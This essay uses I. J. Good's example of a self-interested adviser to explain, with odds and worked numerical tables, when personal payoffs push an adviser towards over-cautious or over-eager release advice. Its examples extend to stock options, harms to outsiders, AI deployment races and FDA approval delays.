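# Conflicts of interest in release advice: when an adviser's personal payoffs differ from the firm's

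## What is the problem of the self-interested adviser?

A self-interested adviser is a person or team that recommends a decision to an organisation and also stands to gain or lose personally from the result. Often their interests agree and no harm follows. When they differ, the adviser has a reason to recommend an option that is worse for the organisation. The organisation asked for advice because it knew less than the adviser, so it may be unable to tell.

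The British statistician I. J. Good gave the example of a firm that asks its scientific adviser whether to release an invention submitted to it (put it into use) or hold it. If the adviser recommends release and the invention fails, the firm loses money and the adviser loses standing, and perhaps a promotion or the job. If the adviser recommends holding it, neither loses anything significant. The adviser may therefore turn down an invention that the firm would have done well to release. Conversely, an adviser who stands to gain a large reward from success and has little to fear from failure may recommend releasing an invention that the firm should hold.

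### Good and the origin of the example

Irving John Good (1916–2009) trained as a pure mathematician at Cambridge. In 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, where he worked under Alan Turing on the German naval Enigma cipher. For the rest of his career, Good defended the Bayesian view that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and that evidence should raise or lower it by an amount one can calculate. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) traces this view to Turing. According to *Good, Irving John* (Cox, 2013), statisticians of the early 1950s respected Good's originality, but his work was too far from their main concerns for them to absorb it easily. Good later wrote on computing as well, including a 1965 paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine".

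The adviser appears in "Rational Decisions", the first chapter of Good's collection *Good Thinking* (1983). What I Just Read's *Good Thinking* (2025), a book blogger's page-by-page notes, records the example. Good first gave the chapter as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society at a weekend conference in Cambridge on 22 September 1951, while he was working for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The society's journal printed it the next year. *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003) also includes a similar paper from a 1953 symposium, published in *Uncertainty and Business Decisions*. The lecture was mainly about the link between probability and rational behaviour, but it also included a method for encouraging people to estimate probabilities accurately, in effect a payment rule for forecasters, as the summary in Good's *Rational Decisions* (1992 reprint) shows.

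### Probability, odds and expected gain

Suppose the invention has a 90 per cent chance of working. Releasing it earns the firm £10 million if it works and loses £30 million if it fails. The firm neither gains nor loses money if it holds the invention back.

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, p/(1 − p). Here they are 0.9/0.1, or 9, so success is nine times as likely as failure. An even chance gives odds of 1, and a 75 per cent chance gives odds of 3. Odds show differences between high probabilities more clearly than percentages do. For example, a rise from 90 to 99 per cent takes the odds from 9 to 99. Good's test for a conflict of interest compares the odds of success with two ratios of loss to gain, the adviser's and the firm's.

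The expected gain from a decision is the sum of its possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. For release this is 0.9 × £10 million − 0.1 × £30 million, or £6 million. This is the average amount the firm would gain over many decisions of the same kind, though on this invention it will either gain £10 million or lose £30 million. The expected gain from holding is zero, so the firm does better to release.

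*Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) opens with the point that a rational decision depends on the value to us of each possible consequence and on how strongly we believe that each will occur. A firm can get either one of these right and the other wrong.

### Utility and money

The adviser receives a £20,000 bonus if the invention works. If it fails, the adviser loses the job and misses out on £120,000 in pay before finding another. The adviser's expected financial gain from release is 0.9 × £20,000 − 0.1 × £120,000, or £6,000. By that measure, the adviser and the firm both prefer release.

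But money is only a rough guide to what an outcome is worth to a particular person. For an adviser with a mortgage and small savings, losing £120,000 may be a disaster, and the bonus merely pleasant. Economists and philosophers call the value of an outcome to a particular person, all things considered, its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the basic rule of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". If each pound lost matters twice as much to this adviser as each pound gained, the expected utility of release becomes 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 240 = −6, measured in thousands of gained pounds. The adviser now prefers to hold, although the firm would still gain from release and nobody's pay has changed.

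Utility also covers things without a price, such as reputation, pride, a quiet life and the good opinion of colleagues. Good's examples, according to the notes by What I Just Read, include insurance, which a person may reasonably buy for peace of mind, and gambling, which some people enjoy for itself. He held that maximising expected utility was the one fundamental principle of rational behaviour, but he used the adviser to introduce a complication, which is that public and private utilities do not always coincide. This is awkward for the principle because the adviser who recommends holding is following it by maximising his or her own expected utility.

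Firms also have utilities, which may not be proportional to money. If a £30 million loss would bankrupt the firm, it should give that loss more than three times the weight of a £10 million gain. For a large firm that can absorb the loss, money is a good enough measure of utility.

### Why the firm asks, and why it cannot easily check

The firm knows roughly what success would earn and what failure would cost, but not how likely each is. The adviser has read the test results, understands the engineering and has perhaps seen similar inventions fail. Foerster and Habermacher observe that decision-makers in organisations typically rely on experts further down the hierarchy who know far more about the issue. The firm could check the adviser's work by repeating it, but it would then pay for the work twice and need someone else competent to do it.

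Suppose the adviser believes the invention has a 90 per cent chance of working but tells the firm 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, the firm's expected gain from release is 0.7 × £10 million − 0.3 × £30 million, or −£2 million, so the firm holds. It then never learns whether the invention would have worked, so it never gets the only evidence that could have counted against the adviser's slant towards holding.

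Even if the firm released the product anyway, it would learn very little from a single result. The strength of evidence can be measured with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A success is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely if the real figure is 90 per cent as it is if the real figure is 70, so it is very weak evidence for the higher figure. To reach a factor of 20 in favour of the true figure, the firm would need results from about 26 comparable releases on average, which would take thirteen years at two releases a year.

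A slant towards release leaves more evidence than a slant against it, because people can see how a released product performs. If an adviser reports a 90 per cent chance of success but believes it is 70 per cent, the adviser thinks failure is three times as likely as reported. But a 90 per cent forecast still allows for one failure in ten, so the adviser can attribute any single failure to bad luck.

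### Advising and deciding

An adviser estimates the risk and makes a recommendation, and the firm decides. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* gives an economic explanation of why this division is hard to maintain. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and argues that real authority depends on who has the information. A board that approves whatever its chief scientist recommends keeps only formal authority. The chief scientist in effect makes the decision, so any private stake the scientist has in the result affects it.

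Good's remedy was for the firm to make the decision itself. It should ask the adviser for estimates of the probabilities, apply its own gains and losses to them, and accept responsibility for the outcome. He said that "leaders of industry should become more probability conscious". Ten years later, in *How Rational Should a Manager be?* (1962), he made the same point to managers, urging them to learn to judge for themselves which of two events is more probable and which of two outcomes is worth more. He saw Bayesians in general as people who advise, as in the entry "gives advice rather than decides" in Virginia Tech's *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003).

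The remedy helps by taking the adviser's valuation of the outcomes out of the calculation. It also moves some of the blame for a failure from the adviser to the firm, so the adviser has less reason to fear one. But the adviser still supplies the probability. An adviser who wants the firm to hold can therefore report a probability, such as 70 per cent, that will lead it to hold, without openly recommending that it do so.

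The economist Bengt Holmström met a similar problem in his first job. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel Prize lecture, Holmström (2016) recalls being sent at 23 to collect data from the factories of Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, for a planning model that would advise top management on where to invest. The factories were to supply figures and headquarters was to choose, much as Good had recommended. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. Holmström came to doubt the data, both for technical reasons and because he feared gaming, and proposed giving up the project. He did not measure how far anyone had slanted a figure, so his account is evidence only of a well-founded suspicion. Still, it shows how quickly people who supply estimates start to think about how the estimates will be used.

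### Three kinds of bad advice

Suppose an adviser tells the firm to "hold" when the probability of success is 90 per cent and release is worth £6 million to the firm on average. The advice is bad for the firm, but that alone does not establish a conflict of interest.

The adviser may be mistaken. Someone who has misread the test results and sincerely puts the probability at 70 per cent will correctly calculate from that figure that the firm should expect to lose £2 million. More data or a second opinion would help here, but changing the adviser's pay would not.

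An adviser may also have the probability right but honestly value the outcomes differently from the firm. Suppose the adviser thinks the firm should count a failure as a loss of £100 million, because customers would be hurt. The expected value of releasing is then 0.9 × £10 million − 0.1 × £100 million, or −£1 million, so the adviser recommends "hold". The firm may disagree, or on reflection it may decide that the adviser is right. As long as the adviser says openly what the figure includes, the firm can replace it with its own. *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making* distinguishes probabilities, which measure degrees of belief, from utilities, which measure value, in discussing a general who must decide how to deploy his troops. Unlike a mistaken adviser, who has the probability wrong, this one differs from the firm about utilities.

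The self-interested adviser knows that release is better for the firm but recommends holding because they would lose their job if the release failed. The adviser has made no mistake and does not disagree with the firm's values.

All three advisers give the same one-word advice. Good's rule of thumb was to state one's judgments and which parts of the argument depend on each, which helps to tell the advisers apart. If advisers must give the probability and the values separately, the firm can see when they disagree about values, but it still cannot tell from a reported probability of 70 per cent whether the adviser believes it.

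An adviser may not notice that a private stake is distorting the advice. The Virginia Tech index of Good's writings has an entry for "Cheating, unconscious (wishful thinking)". An adviser who dreads a failure may read every ambiguous test as a bad sign and end up believing the 70 per cent. That adviser is not lying, so an appeal to honesty would achieve nothing, but the private stake has still produced the wrong number. It is therefore risky to treat the conflict purely as a matter of character.

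### Principals, agents and equity

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. A principal relies on an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct or knowledge it cannot fully observe. Holmström gives as examples a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. The early papers he lists date from 1969 to 1975, almost two decades after Good's lecture. In two of them, Wilson and Ross examined when a principal and an agent who share a risk optimally will have the same preferences among risky prospects, which is close to Good's question. The standard model that followed is about how to pay for effort when the agent dislikes hard work and the principal sees only the results. That model assumes that both sides hold the same beliefs about the probabilities when they sign the contract, whereas Good's firm is trying to buy the adviser's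 beliefs about them.

A common way to bring an agent's interests closer to the principal's is to pay partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to them. Suppose the adviser in the example also owns half of one per cent of the firm, and the value of the shares follows the firm's gains and losses. Success now adds £50,000 to the adviser's £20,000 bonus, and failure adds £150,000 to the £120,000 in lost pay. With lost pounds still counting double, the adviser's expected utility from release is 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 540 = +9, compared with −6 without the shares, so the adviser now prefers release, as the firm does.

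That result depends on the adviser still holding the shares when a failure comes to light. An adviser who can sell a week after a launch needs the product to look good only for that week. Firms therefore often attach a vesting period, a wait before the employee fully owns the shares or may use the options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). Holmström considers it "clearly unsound" that firms in the 1990s let executives sell their incentive options so quickly, and he thinks vesting periods may still be too short. He argues that short vesting encourages short-term thinking and the strategic release of information.

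## When do an adviser's payoffs favour the wrong recommendation?

Giving the adviser shares changed the recommendation because it lowered the ratio of the adviser's possible loss to possible gain. Without shares, the adviser weighed a loss of 240 against a gain of 20, a ratio of 12. With shares, the loss was 540 and the gain 70, a ratio of about 7.7. The odds of success were 9 in both cases, so the adviser preferred to hold without shares, when the ratio was above the odds, and to release with them, when it was below. Good made this comparison into a general test.

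### Good's test

Let p be the probability that the invention will work. If the firm releases it, the firm gains V if it works and loses L if it fails. The adviser personally gains v or loses l. If the firm holds, neither gains or loses anything significant. The firm's expected gain from release is therefore

pV − (1 − p)L.

The firm does better to release when this is above zero, which means that pV is greater than (1 − p)L. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)V gives

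p/(1 − p) > L/V.

The left side is the odds of success, and the right side is the firm's loss-to-gain ratio. This ratio is the firm's threshold: it prefers release when the odds are higher. The same steps with the adviser's payoffs show that the adviser prefers release when p/(1 − p) > l/v. The firm and the adviser want the same decision when the odds are above both ratios or below both, and different decisions when the odds lie between the two ratios.

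Good described the case in which the adviser has the higher ratio:

l/v > p/(1 − p) > L/V.

Here the firm would gain on average from release and the adviser would lose. Good saw this as an ethical problem for the adviser. An adviser with a higher threshold than the firm's is over-cautious. The opposite conflict arises when

L/V > p/(1 − p) > l/v.

The firm should now hold, but the adviser expects to gain from release. An adviser with a lower threshold than the firm's is over-eager.

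Probabilities are often easier to work with than odds. The firm's threshold probability is L/(V + L), and the adviser's is l/(v + l). The conflict range lies between these two thresholds.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, the firm's gain is V = 100 and its loss is L = 300, in units of £100,000. An over-cautious adviser might have v = 1 and l = 9, and an over-eager one v = 2 and l = 1.

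| | Loss-to-gain ratio | Threshold probability | Expected gain from release at p = 0.85 | Expected gain from release at p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 3 | 0.75 | +40 | −60 |
| Over-cautious adviser | 9 | 0.90 | −0.50 | −3.00 |
| Over-eager adviser | 0.5 | 0.33 | +1.55 | +0.80 |

At p = 0.85 the firm should release. The over-eager adviser agrees, but the over-cautious adviser would rather hold, forgoing an expected gain of 40 for the firm to avoid an expected personal loss of half a unit. At p = 0.60 the firm should hold. The over-cautious adviser agrees, but the over-eager adviser wants to release. Each adviser gives good advice on one of the two inventions, so a correct recommendation doesn't prove that the adviser's interests match the firm's.

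This test depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so the size of an adviser's stake is a poor guide to whether there is a conflict. An adviser who stands to gain £50 or lose £450 has the same threshold, 0.90, as one who stands to gain £5 million or lose £45 million. An adviser who takes half of the firm's gains and bears half of its losses has a large stake but no conflict, because their ratio, 150/50 or 3, is the same as the firm's. The firm can count in pounds and the adviser in professional standing, because the units cancel when each divides their own loss by their own gain.

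The same adviser may also be over-cautious about one product and over-eager about another. If the firm stood to lose 1,900 from a failure instead of 300, its threshold would be 0.95, and the adviser with a threshold of 0.90 would be too keen to release.

The size of the stake does matter if the adviser dislikes giving bad advice. Suppose the over-cautious adviser finds giving bad advice as unpleasant as a loss of 0.3. This adviser's expected loss from release at probability p is 10 × (0.90 − p), which is more than 0.3 only when p is below 0.87. Between 0.87 and 0.90, the adviser will accept the loss and recommend release. If v and l were a hundred times as large, the same discomfort would make almost no difference.

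### What bad advice costs the firm

A wrong decision costs the firm little when p is close to its threshold. To see this, write t for the firm's threshold probability, L/(V + L). The expected gain from release can then be rearranged as

pV − (1 − p)L = (V + L)(p − t).

In the example, holding an invention costs the firm an expected 400 × (p − 0.75), which is 4 when p = 0.76 and 60 when p = 0.90. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) uses the same measure for statistical forecasts. When a forecast leads to a different action than the true probability would, the excess cost is the distance between the true probability and the threshold.

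To find the average cost of following an adviser, one has to say how often each value of p comes up. Suppose that p is uniform, meaning that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, that the adviser knows p exactly, and that the firm always follows the recommendation. The adviser costs the firm nothing outside the conflict range. Inside it, the cost rises in a straight line from zero at the firm's threshold to (V + L) times the gap at the adviser's threshold. On a graph this is a triangle, and its area is the average cost per invention:

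(V + L) × (gap between the thresholds)² / 2.

Perfect advice is worth an average of 12.5 to the firm across all inventions, including those it holds. The over-cautious adviser's threshold is 0.15 above the firm's, which reduces this average by 400 × 0.15²/2, or 4.5, to 8.0. The over-eager adviser's threshold is about 0.417 below the firm's, which reduces the average by 34.7, to −22.2. This is worse than never releasing anything, which would earn the firm zero.

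The gap is squared because widening it increases both the number of disagreements and the average loss from each one. The over-cautious adviser disagrees with the firm on 15 per cent of inventions, with an average loss of 30 each. The over-eager adviser disagrees on 42 per cent, with an average loss of 83. The same squaring arises when statisticians judge forecasts without knowing which threshold the user will apply. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that averaging the loss from wrong decisions over all possible thresholds produces the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. They object to including thresholds that nobody would use in practice, and propose averaging only over a plausible range.

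A similar objection applies to the assumption that p is uniform. A firm whose engineers discard weak ideas early may ask its adviser only about inventions with p between 0.80 and 1. If all values in that range are equally likely, the firm should release them all, for an average gain of 60. The over-eager adviser recommends this, so the firm loses nothing by following the advice. The over-cautious adviser rejects half of the inventions, which reduces the average gain to 40. For this firm, the over-cautious adviser is worse than no adviser, because the firm could release everything without asking.

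Which kind of adviser is more expensive depends on the gap between the thresholds, which inventions reach the adviser, and what the firm would do without advice.

Real advisers do not know p exactly, but even an imperfectly informed one may know more than the firm. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when to delegate a decision to a better-informed party with different aims. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and receive nothing. If she decides alone, she always opens it and receives 2 on average. Bob learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared her payoffs, his decisions would raise her average to 2.33. But his payoff from opening the box is hers plus 4 or hers minus 3, with equal probability, so her average when he decides is about 1.92,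 slightly less than she gets by deciding alone. The paper gives a wider margin because its sum leaves out two of the cases in which Bob decides correctly.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only to someone whose values match their own almost perfectly. In Good's test, for example, an adviser with a fixed ratio of 9 agrees with the firm at every probability only when the firm's ratio is also 9, and the firm's ratio will vary from product to product. A poorly matched adviser may still be worth having for a single kind of decision, as the over-cautious adviser is when p is uniform.

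### When holding has consequences

Good's test treats holding as free. But a firm that holds a good product may lose sales, and one that holds a bad product may still suffer a loss, for instance if a rival's similar product fails and customers stop trusting all products of that kind. To allow for this, let r be a party's payoff after release and h its payoff after holding, and add W if the product would work and F if it would fail. Release has the higher expected payoff when

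p × r_W + (1 − p) × r_F > p × h_W + (1 − p) × h_F.

Collecting the terms in p and in (1 − p) gives

p/(1 − p) > (h_F − r_F)/(r_W − h_W).

The numerator is the party's gain from holding, rather than releasing, a product that would fail, and the denominator is its gain from releasing, rather than holding, one that works. If both payoffs from holding are zero, the fraction reduces to L/V for the firm and l/v for the adviser.

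The formula works as a threshold when both differences are positive, but they aren't always. A manager who collects a bonus on launch day and then leaves may gain from release even if the product fails, and so will want to release it however likely failure is. An adviser whose department will close if the product succeeds may want to hold it however likely success is. Someone who has bet against the firm's shares gains if the product fails and loses if it succeeds, so they want release only when failure is likely enough.

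Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic version. The net benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease. The net harm, H, is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who doesn't have it. A doctor should treat when the odds of disease are above H/B. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be almost certain a patient has cancer before starting it.

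A doctor's payoffs can differ from the patient's, just as an adviser's can from the firm's. According to the review *Defensive healthcare practice*, many clinicians agreed that fear of complaints or litigation at least sometimes affects their decisions, although the studies it covered found few examples apart from caesarean sections.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula requires the probabilities and payoffs to be independent. An adviser's payoffs may not meet this condition. Someone who warned of a 40 per cent chance of failure may get less blame when a product fails than someone who put the chance at 5 per cent. In that case l depends on what the adviser reported, so the adviser has no single ratio to compare with the odds.

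Weather warnings show why one should compare the two decisions rather than add up everything that goes wrong. Suppose that protecting a building from a storm costs C, and that a storm causes a loss of L if the building is unprotected. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) explains that a missed storm leaves the owner worse off by only L − C, because the owner would have paid C even with a perfect forecast. The owner should protect the building when the probability of a storm is above C/L. Similarly, the part of a loss that a firm would suffer whether or not it released a product should not count against release.

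### When a competitor may release the product

Good's example assumes that no competitor takes up a rejected invention and makes a visible profit or loss from it. Holding then has a payoff of zero for both the firm and the adviser, because no rival takes the firm's customers and nobody finds out whether the adviser was right to recommend holding.

Suppose instead that a rival always releases a similar product, which works or fails just as the firm's would have. If it works, the firm blames the adviser for recommending against release, which lowers the adviser's payoff by 2. The adviser's ratio falls from 9 to 9/(1 + 2), or 3, the same as the firm's, and the conflict disappears. But the rival's success may also cost the firm 50 in lost sales. The firm's ratio then falls to 300/150, or 2, and its threshold to 0.67, so the adviser, whose threshold is 0.75, is still over-cautious.

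A rival's failure has the opposite effect, because it makes the adviser who recommended holding look wise. If that credit is worth 3 to the adviser, the ratio becomes (3 + 9)/(1 + 2), or 4, and the threshold becomes 0.80. For this adviser, a visible competitor lowers the threshold unless the credit for avoiding a failure is more than nine times the blame for missing a success.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case of competition. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. If either player's system fails, both are ruined, even if one of them held back. The loss from the disaster is therefore part of both h_F and r_F and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so its size does not affect the decision.

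The cancellation is complete only if the rival is certain to release. Suppose the firm in the example would lose the same 300 from a rival's failure as from its own, and nothing from a rival's success. If the rival is sure to release, the firm saves nothing by holding and should release at any probability of success. If there is only an even chance that the rival will release, holding a product that would fail saves an expected 150. The firm's threshold odds of success are then 150/100, or 1.5, a probability of 0.60. The estimated likelihood that a rival will release can therefore also change the decision, and an over-eager adviser has a reason to exaggerate it.

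Tan also considers a player who believes its own system is safer than the rival's. The size of the disaster then affects the decision again, but a larger disaster favours release, because deploying first prevents the rival from deploying something more dangerous. The players most worried about a disaster may therefore be the most eager to race, if they trust their own precautions more than other people's.

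AI companies take their rivals into account. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses a model's "marginal risk", roughly the risk that the model adds to what already exists.

### Losses to people outside the firm

So far the calculation has included only the firm and its adviser. Suppose a failure would also cost customers and bystanders 1,200, which the firm does not pay. The total loss from failure is then 1,500, while the gain from success is still 100. The public threshold, which counts gains and losses both inside and outside the firm, is therefore odds of success of 15 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

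At p = 0.85, release has an expected gain of 40 for the firm and an expected loss of 180 for outsiders, so the expected net loss is 140. The over-cautious adviser, who recommends holding for private reasons, therefore acts against the firm's interests but in the public's.

The table shows the average result per invention when p is uniform and the firm releases only above the threshold given.

| Whose threshold the firm applies | Threshold | Average gain to the firm | Average gain to everyone |
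|---|---|---|---|
| Over-eager adviser's | 0.33 | −22.2 | −288.9 |
| Firm's own | 0.75 | 12.5 | −25.0 |
| Over-cautious adviser's | 0.90 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Public threshold | 0.94 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

When effects on outsiders are counted, an adviser who serves the firm perfectly produces an average loss of 25, so everyone taken together would be better off if the firm never released anything. Following the over-cautious adviser produces a small average gain. This adviser is closer to the public than the firm is whenever the external loss exceeds about 171, so the loss does not have to be as large as 1,200.

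Economists describe the same gap for AI. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI that can expose it to security breaches. When part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders, the firm deploys at least as much as would be best for society, and often more. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the point to releasing models that make cyberattacks easier, where the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and companies do not fully account for them.

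External losses of this kind are hard to quantify. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts by their chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracting the harm expected without AI. For a model that can sometimes complete an entire simulated attack on a company network, they calculate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies added harm of about $67 billion a year if anyone could use the model. They chose many of the inputs for illustration, and the true figure could be very different. They do not use the calculation to decide whether a company should release a model.

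Outsiders can also gain from a product. If a new medicine works, patients may benefit far more than the manufacturer does. Suppose success is worth 900 to outsiders and failure costs them nothing. The public ratio is then 300/1,000, or 0.3, and the public threshold is 0.23. The firm is already too cautious from the public's point of view, and the over-cautious adviser makes it more so.

### Is "conflict of interest" a criticism?

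In Good's test, "conflict of interest" means only that the odds lie between two ratios, although people usually mean the phrase as an accusation. Whether the over-cautious adviser does anything wrong by recommending "hold" at p = 0.85 depends on whose interests the adviser ought to serve.

The firm can fairly complain that it asked for advice based on its own gains and losses, and the adviser used different ones without saying so. The people who would bear an expected loss of 180 have no such complaint, and may be glad that the adviser's worry about keeping a job affected the advice.

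But the adviser's caution protects outsiders only by luck. The adviser's threshold of 0.90 depends on personal payoffs, not on the harm to outsiders. If a failure cost outsiders nothing, the public threshold would be 0.75, and if it cost them 12,000, the public threshold would be above 0.99, but the adviser's would be 0.90 in both cases. An adviser who cared about outsiders would become more cautious as the possible harm to them grew. A firm or regulator that wants to protect the public would do better to include the external loss in the calculation than to rely on advisers' caution.

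The best adviser for a firm is not necessarily the one who thinks most like it. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) examines an expert who has to make an effort to learn which action is best. The employer can do better with an expert who is initially less certain of the answer, because that expert will consider a wider range of actions. This expert differs from the employer in beliefs, not payoffs, so the result does not justify a private stake.

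The firm can most reasonably object to concealment. If an adviser quietly adjusts the probability instead of openly counting the 1,200, the firm has no chance to dispute that figure.

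## What sets an adviser's personal ratio of loss to gain?

An adviser's v and l depend on the terms of the job and on what others think of the adviser afterwards. The table starts from the over-cautious adviser's payoffs (v = 1, l = 9) and changes one feature of the job at a time. The firm's payoffs (V = 100, L = 300) and its threshold of 0.75 stay the same.

| Change to the over-cautious adviser's job | Loss-to-gain ratio | Threshold probability |
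|---|---|---|
| None | 9/1 = 9 | 0.90 |
| Twice the blame for a failure | 18/1 = 18 | 0.95 |
| Bonus of 2 if the product works | 9/3 = 3 | 0.75 |
| Bonus of 2 on launch, even if the product then fails | 7/3 = 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Career penalty of 4 for recommending a hold | 5/5 = 1 | 0.50 |
| Two-in-three chance of leaving before a failure appears | 3/1 = 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 per cent of the firm's shares | 24/6 = 4 | 0.80 |
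| Options on 5 per cent of the shares | 9/6 = 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Feels 1 per cent of a loss of 1,200 to outsiders | 21/1 = 21 | 0.95 |

### Bonuses and penalties

A bonus for success raises the gain v but doesn't change the loss l. A launch bonus of the same size moves the threshold further than a success bonus does, because the adviser keeps it even if the product fails, which cuts the loss from 9 to 7. A launch bonus of 9 or more would fully offset the blame.

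Punishing holds has the same effect as rewarding launches. Suppose managers pass over anyone who blocks a launch, whether or not the product would have worked, and the adviser loses 4 as a result. Releasing a product that fails is now only 5 worse for the adviser than holding it, and releasing one that works is 5 better. The ratio is (9 − 4)/(1 + 4), or 1, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.50, below the firm's 0.75. The adviser was too cautious and is now too eager to release. At p = 0.60, the adviser expects to lose 3 by recommending release and 4 by recommending a hold, so recommends release, at an expected loss to the firm of 60.

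A hold penalty of 1.5 would have made the two thresholds equal. To set it, the firm would have to know the adviser's v and l, which include private matters such as how much the adviser minds embarrassment.

### Leaving before the failure appears

An adviser who has moved to another employer by the time a product fails may escape the blame. If the chance of escaping it is two in three, the adviser's expected loss falls from 9 to 3. This lowers the threshold if the adviser still gets the credit for a success. If leaving forfeits the credit as well, v falls in the same proportion as l and the threshold stays at 0.90. Departures therefore lower the threshold most when successes show early and failures late, as when sales figures arrive within months but a safety defect takes years to emerge.

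Advisers may also have some control over the timing. *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions* (Hirshleifer, 1993), a review of how managers build reputations, describes incentives to make short-term indicators look better and to bring good news forward and delay bad news. Someone who expects to leave soon has more reason to do both.

### Shares, limited liability and options

An adviser who owns a fraction s of the firm bears that fraction of its gains and losses as well as the personal ones. The ratio becomes

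(l + sL)/(v + sV).

As s grows, the adviser's ratio approaches the firm's ratio of 3, whether it started above or below it. A 5 per cent holding lowers the over-cautious adviser's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises the over-eager adviser's (v = 2, l = 1) from 0.33 to 0.70.

This works only if shareholders bear all of the firm's losses. Under limited liability, they can lose only the value of their shares. If the firm's shares are worth 200 in total, a failure that costs 300 wipes out the shareholders and leaves creditors to bear the other 100. An adviser whose only stake is shares then has a ratio of 200/100, or 2, and a threshold of 0.67. At p = 0.70, the shareholders expect to gain 10 from release and the creditors expect to lose 30. The adviser wants to release, although shareholders and creditors together would be better off if the firm held.

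Concern for reputation has the opposite effect. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, show that managers protecting their reputations favour relatively safe projects. This brings them closer to the firm's lenders, even though shareholders hire and fire them. In the example, an over-cautious adviser with 6 per cent of this 200 firm has a ratio of (9 + 12)/(1 + 6), exactly 3. Fear of failure and limited liability cancel out here, but they would not for a product with different stakes.

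Stock options lower the ratio more than shares do. An option to buy shares at today's price pays out if the price rises and is worthless if it falls. Counting only their final payout, options add to v and add nothing to l, so options on 5 per cent of the shares lower the over-cautious adviser's ratio to 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the shares themselves. An adviser whose only stake was these options would have a ratio of zero. Options to buy at a price far below today's behave more like shares, because they lose value if the share price falls.

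A large holding of ordinary shares can make an adviser too cautious. Suppose each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to the adviser, which is a standard way to represent aversion to risk. Suppose also that the firm's shares are worth 400, and that success adds a quarter to their value while failure removes three quarters. An investor with 1 per cent of their wealth in the firm then has a ratio of about 3.0, the same as the firm's. The ratio rises to 4.0 for an adviser with half their wealth in the firm, and to 6.2 for one with all of it there, which gives a threshold of 0.86. Employees often have much of their wealth tied to the firm, since their salaries depend on it as well as their shares.

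### Concern for the people harmed

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) models an adviser who earns commissions but also cares whether the customer ends up with the right product. The adviser may care because of a fine for unsuitable advice, the loss of future business, or a professional concern for the customer's well-being. The first two are ordinary parts of l. The paper represents the third as a fixed weight on the customer's own gain or loss.

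Even a small weight on harm to outsiders can raise an adviser's threshold a great deal, because that harm may be very large compared with one person's salary. If a failure costs outsiders 1,200 and the adviser feels 1 per cent of that as a personal loss, l rises by 12. The over-eager adviser's threshold then rises from 0.33 to 0.87, well above the firm's.

Moral concern can also make an adviser less cautious. If a medicine's success is worth 900 to patients and its failure does them no harm, the same 1 per cent adds 9 to v. The over-cautious adviser's ratio then falls to 9/10 and the threshold to 0.47.

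### Visible and invisible errors

The over-cautious adviser loses 9 from a failed release but nothing from holding back a good product, because a failed release is public and a mistaken hold usually stays hidden.

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, have long made this argument about its officials. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a harmful drug produces victims whom reporters can interview, and the people who approved it get the blame. A patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it, and the patient's doctor may not have either. The essay adds that complaints and medical reviews tend to get a bad approval corrected, whereas nothing comparable exposes a wrongful delay.

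Henry Miller, a former FDA official, describes a case from the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is one critic's recollection of one case, but it separates the motive from the evidence unusually well because both officials thought the drug was safe and effective.

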